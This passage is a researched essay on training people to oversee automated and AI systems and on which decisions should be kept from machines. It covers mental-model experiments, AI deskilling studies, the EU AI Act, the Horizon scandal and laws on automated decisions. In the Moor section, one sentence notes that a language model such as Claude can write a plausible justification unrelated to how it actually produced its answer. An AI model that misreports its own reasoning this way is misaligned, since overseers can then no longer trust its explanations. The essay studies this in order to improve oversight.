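*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; also published as a journal article in 1984) reports experiments with a panel that had a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for when something inside had failed. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a description, which said that the panel fired the phasers (beam weapons) of the starship in *Star Trek*. In this description, power flowed from the ship through a booster into a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector determined which accumulator could feed the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button.

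Anyone who understood the diagram could work out most of the procedures from the lights. The table shows how someone told to fire from the main accumulator would reason.

| What the operator sees | What the diagram implies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The booster light stays off | No power can reach the phasers | Report a fault and switch off |
| The booster light is on but the main accumulator's light is off | The main accumulator has failed, but the secondary one may work | Select the secondary accumulator and press its button |
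| Both lights are on, but pressing the main button has no effect | Power is reaching the phasers, so the phasers have failed | Report a fault without trying the secondary accumulator |

The group with the explanation learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, it got 80 per cent of its attempts right, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures longer than necessary. After a week, the group with the explanation took an available shortcut 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the rote group.

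The explanation also had drawbacks. People needed 1,141 seconds to learn it and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so they finished training more than six minutes behind the rote group. It also encouraged people to conclude too early that the device could not work and never press the first firing button. This mistake made up 28 per cent of the explained group's errors and 5 per cent of the rote group's. Neither group coped well with the situation in the last row of the table. Most people tried the secondary accumulator anyway, and after a week only 11 per cent of the explained group and 21 per cent of the rote group handled the situation correctly.

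In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who knew the diagram needed about 9 actions per malfunction and the other five about 23. Those without the diagram tried combinations of switches in order, and some suspected that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. By their third run, however, they needed no more actions than the other group had needed on its second, so trial and error eventually worked just as well on a device this small.

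Kieras and Bovair concluded that an explanation helps only if people can use it to infer what to do, so it can be superficial. Their description did not say how an accumulator stores energy, because people don't need to know that to choose a button. They also expected an explanation to be useless for something as simple as making a telephone call, and possibly harmful if people misunderstood it. For a very complex system, the explanation might be too complex to be worth learning.

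In a follow-up experiment that tested this condition directly, Kieras (1984, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*) gave 30 people different accounts of the same panel and counted how many actions they needed to work out each procedure. People who learned which control affected which part needed 6.3 actions on average, whether or not the account mentioned starships. Another group read a text of similar length about the imaginary physics of phasers, which didn't explain what the controls were connected to. They needed 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for people who had no account, and the difference was not statistically significant. These last two groups had only five people each, so the physics may have helped a little, but far less than knowing the connections.

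### Recipes for pilots

The courses that Sarter and Woods observed at an airline were closer to the rote group's training. Instructors taught Boeing 737-300 pilots what Sarter and Woods called "recipes" for particular tasks. At the end, the pilots had to carry out a list of automation procedures in a simulator, such as entering a flight plan and setting up a holding pattern. The crews' later difficulties showed that a recipe for one task does not cover interactions between parts of the system.

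Sarter and Woods proposed that training include an overview of how the whole system is organised, so that pilots could reason about situations they had not practised. They also wanted training to continue after the initial course. Airlines would tell pilots more about rarely used features, let them practise difficult situations that are unsafe to try with passengers on board, and follow up surprises that they or their colleagues had experienced. Ordinary flying is a poor substitute for this training because pilots have little time to explore and can usually avoid the modes they don't understand, which gives them less reason to learn them.

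The researchers also noticed a more practical problem. In six of the ten crews, only one pilot had flown a computerised aircraft before. That pilot often had to wait while the other learned the basics, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing things down.

Sarter and Woods did not test their proposal against the existing course. The control-panel experiments give some reason to think it would work, and also suggest what the overview should contain. Pilots would benefit, for example, from learning that a programmed descent will not begin unless they have also dialled a lower altitude into a separate panel. They would then know how the two controls are connected and what to do. A lecture on how the computer calculates the most economical descent might not prevent any mistakes, even if it were accurate and interesting.

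### A writing assistant with planted errors

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, made a similar comparison with an AI system and got a different result. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to each write a cover letter for a customer service job. Participants wrote in a text editor and could press a key to see up to five suggestions for how to continue. They could also type instructions, such as asking for a more positive tone. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a mistake in grammar or spelling.

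Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates a set of suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the user's text and instructions affect the results. In the terms used earlier, the short video was meant to produce a functional model and the long one a structural model.

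People who watched the longer video understood the assistant better, judging by their answers to questions about how it worked. They did worse on a question about whether it used AI at all, but Rismani and colleagues think they misread it. However, they accepted more flawed suggestions, and their letters had more errors, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

| Measure | Result for people taught how the assistant worked | Effect size | Statistical evidence |
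|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per word suggested by Grammarly, a checking program | More errors | d = 0.67 | Significant |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, per word of the letter | More | r = 0.35 | Significant, but exploratory |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | Higher | r = 0.25 | Not significant (p = 0.084) |
| Ease of use, as rated by participants | Easier | d = 0.60 | Significant only before correcting for the number of ratings compared |

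The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.67 means that a random letter from the group with the longer video would have more errors than a random letter from the other group about 68 per cent of the time. The effect size r comes from ranking all the participants, and the 0.35 in the second row corresponds to about 70 per cent. These differences are moderate, and the groups overlap a lot.

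Most of the other measures showed no reliable difference. The groups asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them and gave instructions at similar rates, and wrote similar shares of the letters themselves. Human raters found both groups' letters equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone. Both groups felt about equally in control and gave similar ratings for the assistant's usefulness, the quality of their letters and their sense of having written them.

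This result should be treated with caution, partly because a pilot study with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, flawed suggestions made up 11 per cent of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22 per cent of those accepted by the others, an effect size of 0.83. The researchers used this result to decide how many participants the main study needed. The pilot may have been misleading because it was so small, but the reversal shows how much such results can vary. The main comparison of errors also used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but the difference is large enough to be statistically significant in a two-sided test as well.

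The groups also differed in their share of native English speakers, who made up two-thirds of those who saw the short video but only 42 per cent of those who saw the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this explained the acceptance of flawed suggestions, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. All the participants were novices doing one short task with one type of error, so the result may not apply to people who use an assistant every day, or to mistakes of fact.

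### What kind of explanation helps

The two results are easier to reconcile if we compare what people could deduce from each explanation. Someone who knew that the panel's booster fed both accumulators could deduce that changing accumulators would not help when the booster failed. But knowing that a language model had produced a sentence and that a filter had let it through did not allow anyone to deduce that its verb was wrong. They had to read the sentence carefully, which people who had not seen the longer video could do just as well. By Kieras and Bovair's condition, the longer video should not have made people better at finding the errors.

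That explains why it didn't help, but not why it might have done harm. Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a cause, since an explanation can make a system seem competent, and someone who finds it easy to use may check it less. They also mention that people may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar, or thought a polished letter wasn't worth the extra effort. We can't tell from the experiment which of these is right, because participants in both groups said in interviews that they had noticed errors, and no one described leaving them in.

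The tasks also gave people different feedback. On the panel, the light failed to flash after a wrong action, so an operator with a slightly wrong idea of the panel would soon find out. The assistant inserted flawed suggestions as smoothly as correct ones, and nobody told the writers how many errors they had missed, so a writer who overrated the assistant could finish the letter without realizing it.

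An explanation of an AI system can still meet Kieras and Bovair's condition. For example, the writing assistant sent the model only a limited amount of the most recent text. A writer who knew this could infer that suggestions for a long document might contradict an early chapter, and check for that. Similarly, Rismani and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Instructors could therefore test each part of a course by asking what students would do or check differently after learning it.

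### Practising on failures

Nobody can yet fully explain why a language model makes a particular mistake, so training may have to concentrate on where it makes mistakes. The simplest such training is to warn operators, but having them experience the mistakes seems to work better. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw the program give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could be wrong. In the test, those who had seen it fail checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. Even so, participants did not check everything they needed to, and the study was too small to show how many serious mistakes the extra checking would prevent.

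*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), by Hussein Mozannar, Jimin Lee and colleagues, tests a way to teach people when to rely on an AI. The method finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and describes each group in words. For a program that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs, a group might be night-time scenes of a highway. Trainees practise on examples from each group by giving an answer, seeing whether they and the AI were right, and then reading a rule about when to rely on the AI. This training improved accuracy on the photographs by about 5 per cent. It did not help on a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Giving people the advice without the practice made them less accurate.

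Feedback may distinguish such practice from ordinary use, which did not make people better at predicting a chatbot's choices. A course can make trainees commit to an answer and then show them whether it was right. It can also include far more failures than normal work does. But trainees who see a system fail in half the examples may come to distrust it everywhere, so they also need to know how often it fails in normal use.

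Lessons about failures can go out of date when the developer updates the system. Sarter and Woods already listed changes in flight software as a source of difficulty for crews, and Rismani and colleagues point out that AI systems change so quickly that it is hard to say what a correct mental model would be. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied the problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measured an update's compatibility with users' experience as

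compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handle them personally. The new version is right in 85 cases, including 70 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. It makes 15 errors instead of 20, but ten of them are in cases where the user has learned to accept the answer without checking. If the user always handles the familiar 20 correctly, the update raises the number of errors that get through from zero to ten.

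In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, an update that made an AI more accurate could make people who worked with it perform worse, if its new errors conflicted with what they had learned. Retraining staff after every update would be expensive, and impossible if the supplier does not tell them what has changed. It would be more practical for the supplier to test each new version on the cases the old one got right and send users examples of any it now gets wrong. Training in a general habit, such as checking figures against an independent record, should remain useful through more updates than a list of the AI's weak spots would.

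### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The work itself may also erode the skills that operators gain from training. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, suggests that the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about may happen within months. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without the system. In the three months before it was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

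All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop cannot be explained by beginners who had never learned to search. But the study did not randomly assign patients or doctors to conditions, and other things may have changed at the same time, such as the number of examinations or which patients doctors chose to examine without AI. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Unless the AI made them worse while they were using it, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Loss of skill plausibly explains part of the drop, but the study does not establish how much.

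A randomised experiment with programmers gives better evidence on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks with Trio, a code library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67 per cent. The group with the assistant also finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it.

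How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who handed the work over to it, or kept asking it to fix their errors, generally scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, generally scored 65 per cent or more. But participants chose how to use it, so the second group may have scored higher because they were more curious or capable to begin with. The experiment also covered only about an hour's work with one library, so it does not show whether programmers would catch up after several weeks, as the people without a diagram did on the control panel.

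An employer who wants staff to supervise an AI system may therefore need to set aside some work for them to do without it. Pilots can fly some approaches by hand, and doctors can examine some patients unaided. This takes time, and if the AI is better at the task, some patients may get a worse examination so that their doctors can keep up their skills. Simulators avoid that problem, but only where a realistic one exists.

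### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes training a legal duty. The original Article 4 required companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge and skills to use such systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), weakened that duty. Suppliers and users now have to take measures to help their staff, and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, develop AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by a German learning platform, explains that they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

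The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), justifies the change on the grounds that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies. It also tells the European Commission and member states to help, for example by offering training and information.

The old standard was also weak, because nobody had defined a sufficient level of AI literacy. The participants who watched the longer video would have passed many tests of it, yet they let more errors through. But the new duty is even further from a test of performance, because an organisation could meet it with a general course on how language models work and never find out whether its staff can recognise a wrong answer from the system they use.

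The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The same amendments postponed that requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products.

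## Which decisions should be kept away from systems nobody understands?

An organisation whose staff cannot learn to oversee a system well can choose not to use it, or to keep it out of certain decisions. People give three reasons for doing so: nobody can check the system well enough, some judgements belong to people however skilled machines become, and nobody is accountable for what a machine decides. People often confuse these reasons, but a remedy for one may not address another. Better testing could ease the worry about checking, and a clear liability law could ease the worry about accountability, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never be a judge.

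### Software that gets no rehearsal

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel of nine scientists advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his view that nobody would ever be able to program the battle-management computers reliably, or to assume that they would work against a salvo of missiles. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had not based his conclusions on politics or policy.

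Parnas argued that testing reveals less about software than about most of what engineers build. A bridge responds smoothly to its load, so engineers can test it at a few weights and infer what happens in between. A large program has a vast number of distinct states, and a successful test of one says little about the others. Such programs become dependable mainly through use, as people run into faults and programmers correct them. The missile shield could not have become dependable this way. Its designers could not know what weapons and decoys an attacker would send, nobody could stage a realistic trial, and the battle would end before anyone could correct the program.

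A system that fails at random in one use out of 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 realistic trials without failing. So a buyer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and about 3 million for a rate below one in a million. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, 1993) uses reasoning of this kind to argue that testing cannot establish the extreme reliability expected of some safety-critical software. A benefits office can get its 3,000 trials by having experienced staff decide the same claims independently, but the missile shield could not have had even one realistic trial.

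The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas. In its December 1985 report, it concluded that the software was feasible if the designers gave up tight central coordination and let groups of weapons work largely on their own, which would make each part simpler to test. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, was more cautious than Parnas and judged that reliable software for the shield "may be impossible". The United States never built the system, so nobody found out who was right. Computer-checked proofs have since become much easier to produce, but a proof about a missile shield would need a description of the attack, which the enemy would choose.

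In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow expected serious accidents in any technology that has both complex interaction and tight coupling, however careful the staff were. Complex interaction means that small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot grasp at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to break the sequence. Perrow thought that additional safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. He proposed abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting genetic engineering and some shipping, and keeping but improving aviation and chemical plants. He based this ranking on how bad an accident could be and how costly the alternatives were.

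Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow with studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers, which run complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. Flying also became several times safer after the 1980s, while cockpits became more automated and harder to understand. Abstaining can also do harm. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal caused far more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. A country that closed its reactors and burned more coal could therefore avoid a rare catastrophe but lose more lives. Perrow's test includes the cost of the alternative, so this is an objection to his verdict on nuclear power, not to the test.

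Sherry, Feary and colleagues report in *Autopilot Tutor* that many airlines did not want to train pilots on autopilot functions they considered too complex. Instead, the airlines put a placard on the function or taught pilots to use it only in limited ways. This is an easy solution if pilots have another way to do the same job. But the function stays in the computer, where crews may still set it off by accident. It stays partly because recertifying the aircraft makes removing anything very expensive. Sherry and colleagues wanted to teach the difficult functions with practice software derived from the autopilot's code, but they had not yet tested whether pilots learned more from it.

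### Rosenberg's remedies and Rudin's rule

In the last chapter of her thesis, Rosenberg recommended something between full use and abandonment, and wanted people to treat program verification with humility. A proof, a set of tests and an informal explanation each catch different mistakes, so an important system needs all three, and even then its owners should expect reliability rather than correctness. She warned that a complicated verifier could become one more layer that nobody understood. She also wanted designers to tell users where a system falls short of its specification, so they can decide how far to depend on it.

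Rosenberg also advised people to ask, before anyone writes a program, whether they need the system at all, and to compare the options on ethical grounds, such as their effect on liberty and dignity, as well as on safety and ease of use. They might then use the computer for part of the work and leave the rest to people. If a system had already grown too far, they should cut it back until it left room for human alternatives. This advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because the people who ask whether an organisation needs a system are often those who want to buy or sell it, and Rosenberg gave no test by which they would have to answer no.

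Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can understand. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compared it with a rule that her group's software had found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check it in a minute.

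Rudin doubts that explaining an unreadable model afterwards can replace using a readable one. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a complete copy of it, and one that matches in 90 per cent of cases misleads people in the rest without showing them which cases those are. She suggests that nobody should use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report the accuracy of the best readable alternative.

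The proposal is most convincing where the data consist of a few meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. It is less useful for images or free text, where a short rule is seldom nearly as accurate as a neural network. People may also not benefit from a readable model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

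Even so, readability has a benefit that the apartment experiment did not measure. Anyone who reads the Broward County rule can see that being a young man counts against a defendant. A judge might accept that the prediction is as accurate as any other and still refuse to keep someone in jail for his age and sex, and testing cannot settle whether the judge is right to refuse.

### Judgements that belong to people

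Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* makes the best-known case for leaving some tasks to people. Buchanan (1976), reviewing the book, described it as being about the immorality of using computers for "tasks that ought to be done only by humans". According to Just Tech's summary, the book's central distinction is between deciding, which is calculation that people can eventually program, and choosing, which takes judgement, including emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

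Weizenbaum ruled out two kinds of computer project. He thought it obscene to give computers work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people. He also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need that people could not easily meet another way. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on conversations. Many people who cannot type now depend on it, so his rule would have prevented this benefit as well as the surveillance he feared.

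*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Joseph Weizenbaum's views, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as tasks he wanted to keep from computers, "especially" because large AI programs are incomprehensible. Incomprehensibility is a reason to doubt that anyone can check a program. But it was not his only reason, because he made clear in his quarrel with John McCarthy that he would reject even a machine therapist that people could read and test.

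In a 1976 review called *An Unreasonable Book*, McCarthy agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do, but he saw no reason to forbid machine psychotherapy if it cured people. He compared Weizenbaum's objection to the old religious objection to dissecting corpses. People had learned to study the body as a machine without ceasing to value the person. McCarthy also feared that moral rules as vague as Weizenbaum's would give power to whoever interpreted them.

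In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) said he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns because it learns about the world through experiences unlike a person's. On machine therapists, he noted that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it did. He accepted that a surgeon has to treat the patient as an object while operating, but he feared that a machine therapist would make patients see themselves as objects, which he thought they should never have to do. He also thought people needed no expert interpreters to guide them on moral questions.

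*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues, compared 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders who were given access to a chatbot called Therabot with 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group, whose members rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients in other studies had rated their bond with human therapists. This is some evidence against the claim that machine therapy necessarily makes patients feel like objects, although the researchers did not ask about that directly, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. The trial lasted only weeks, so it could not test Weizenbaum's larger fear about how a whole culture would come to see people.

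The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* gives a different reason for keeping moral decisions from computers. It argues that a person knows torture is wrong partly from having felt pain, whereas a computer that feels nothing could know moral facts only superficially. It does not claim that computers would decide worse. Some defendants may well want a sentence from somebody who understands what years in prison would be like, but others would rather have the shorter or fairer sentence, whoever passed it. The argument shows that a machine's judgement lacks this kind of understanding, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy people should give up to have it.

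### Moor's case for testing competence

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) argues that such questions should mostly depend on evidence, and that only testing can show how well a computer makes a given kind of decision. Weizenbaum had written that computers might reach correct verdicts, but always on bases that no human should accept. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat people in an unfamiliar society better than anyone in it can, and a computer that has never had an infection may be good at choosing antibiotics.

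How to test competence depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, as in picking the winner of a horse race, a record of results is enough and the reasons don't matter. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, people cannot count right and wrong answers, so they have to examine the justifications. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion. Experts found its recommended treatments acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

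Moor also rejected three rules, which would bar computers from making decisions that people want to make, can make better, or cannot override. He argued against the third by imagining a country where computers drove far more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever passengers took over. The only decisions he ruled out for computers were those about people's basic goals and values, and the priorities among them. He thought any other use should depend on whether it would serve those goals in the particular situation.

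His test for fuzzy decisions has held up less well than the rest. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had actually applied, so a doctor who found a bad reason had found a fault in the program. A language model can write an excellent justification that has little to do with how it produced the answer, as Claude did when it explained its addition. Grading the justification may then show only how well the model writes justifications. The examiner needs other evidence, such as whether changing an irrelevant detail in the case changes the decision.

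Moor's limit on values is also hard to apply. The philosopher Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that values are too closely intertwined with computers' decisions for anyone to keep computers from choosing them. In the Broward County rule, for example, somebody chose to predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and to count wrongly predicting an arrest as equally bad as wrongly predicting none. Those are choices about priorities, and whoever installs the program adopts them. People can still make such choices themselves if they identify them and decide them openly before the program runs, but a court that buys a secret formula cannot do this.

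### Judges are opaque too

People who want to keep a decision from a machine have to compare the machine with the person who would decide instead. Moor noted that we routinely accept other people as competent without knowing anything about their inner workings. But in *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge at the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 5 per cent. Each judge could give reasons in every case, but the outcome plainly depended on something else as well.

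*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. By law, the judges were to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm's predictions could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed dates. These estimates come from simulations, and the judges may have had other aims, such as sparing someone who would lose a job. Even a much smaller gain would mean that some people were jailed needlessly because the algorithm wasn't used.

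These findings refute the argument that only people can be trusted with such decisions because only people can be understood. They give weaker support for handing the decisions to algorithms. An appeal court can question a judge's reasons, and a harsh judge hears only some of the cases. A faulty program may decide all of them, and because it treats everyone the same way, comparing courtrooms would not reveal the fault. One sensible use of an algorithm is therefore to identify judges whose decisions are far from the norm, which doesn't require giving it authority to decide cases.

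### Who answers for the result?

Rosenberg noticed that large systems have no identifiable authors, so usually nobody feels directly responsible for what they produce. Some of her contemporaries suggested making the computer responsible for its share of a joint decision, but she could not see what that would mean for the people affected. She believed that computer professionals have a special duty to question the results of their work, and that keeping silent about a new system amounts to approving it. She also believed that society should consider whether people who build unacceptable systems could be sued or jailed.

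Moor agreed that a computer can cause harm without being morally or legally responsible for it, so people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computer is and why they are using it. In his example, a company announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, although managers chose the figure and the computer only listed the employees with the least seniority.

Courts can deal with the simpler versions of this excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A legislature can go further and make whoever uses a system liable for its errors, even if they were not careless. So if nobody is answerable for a system, that is usually a reason to name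 someone before it starts. It is a reason not to use the system only if no penalty or payment could make up for the harm. But naming someone protects people only if those held responsible can find the fault, and the Post Office held people responsible who could not.

### How Horizon's figures became convictions

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. The system recorded each sale, payment and transfer and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall. The Post Office treated subpostmasters as liable for shortfalls under their contracts and generally demanded the money. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts that they knew did not balance, because otherwise they could not open the next day. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

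The Post Office could investigate and prosecute cases itself, so the organisation claiming the money also decided whether to treat a shortfall as a crime. It insisted that Horizon was robust, and many subpostmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her expert suggested faults that might have caused the loss, but he had too few of Horizon's records to show that any of them had. An engineer from Fujitsu gave evidence for the prosecution. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was detecting theft.

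The law made such a defence harder. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Law Commission recommended dropping this requirement in 1997, partly because it thought that most computer errors were immediately obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts went back to the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The bug at Dalmellington fitted neither of the Law Commission's categories, since it was hard to see and only looked like a clerk's mistake. The evidence against the presumption was in error logs held by Fujitsu, which defendants often did not know about.

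Between 1999 and 2015, courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon data. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards. In July 2025 the public inquiry reported in its first volume that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

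Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it. The ministry wanted to separate evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone works. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, had proposed a two-stage procedure. The party relying on a computer's output would first disclose the system's known faults, its audits and how its owners manage changes. If these raised doubts, that party, which holds the records, would have to prove that none of the problems could have affected the evidence.

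Rosenberg's idea of a partial solution suits Horizon better than a ban on computers in accounting, since nobody proposes that post offices return to paper. It was reasonable to let Horizon add up a branch's transactions and report a difference. But the Post Office needed other evidence, such as signs that cash had left the branch, before concluding that a particular person had taken the money. Reserving the decisions for people would not have helped, because investigators, prosecutors, juries and judges already made all of them, relying on a figure they could not check.

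### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Some laws follow Weizenbaum in protecting particular kinds of judgement. In 1978, two years after his book, France passed a data protection law that banned one use of computers in court. Article 47 of the law now forbids judges to base a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. For example, a computer may apply a fixed tax rate, but an official has to decide whether a hardship is serious enough for an exception.

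Illinois has banned Weizenbaum's main example, therapy conducted by a computer. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act would prevent a company from selling a chatbot like Therabot as therapy in the state, whatever its trial results. That protects patients from bad programs, but it also keeps a good one from people who are waiting for a therapist.

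The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers a wider range of decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A company could try to evade the article by having a clerk approve every result, so that no decision is "solely" automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The United Kingdom, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025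 allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can object and ask for a human review, and keeps the tighter limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

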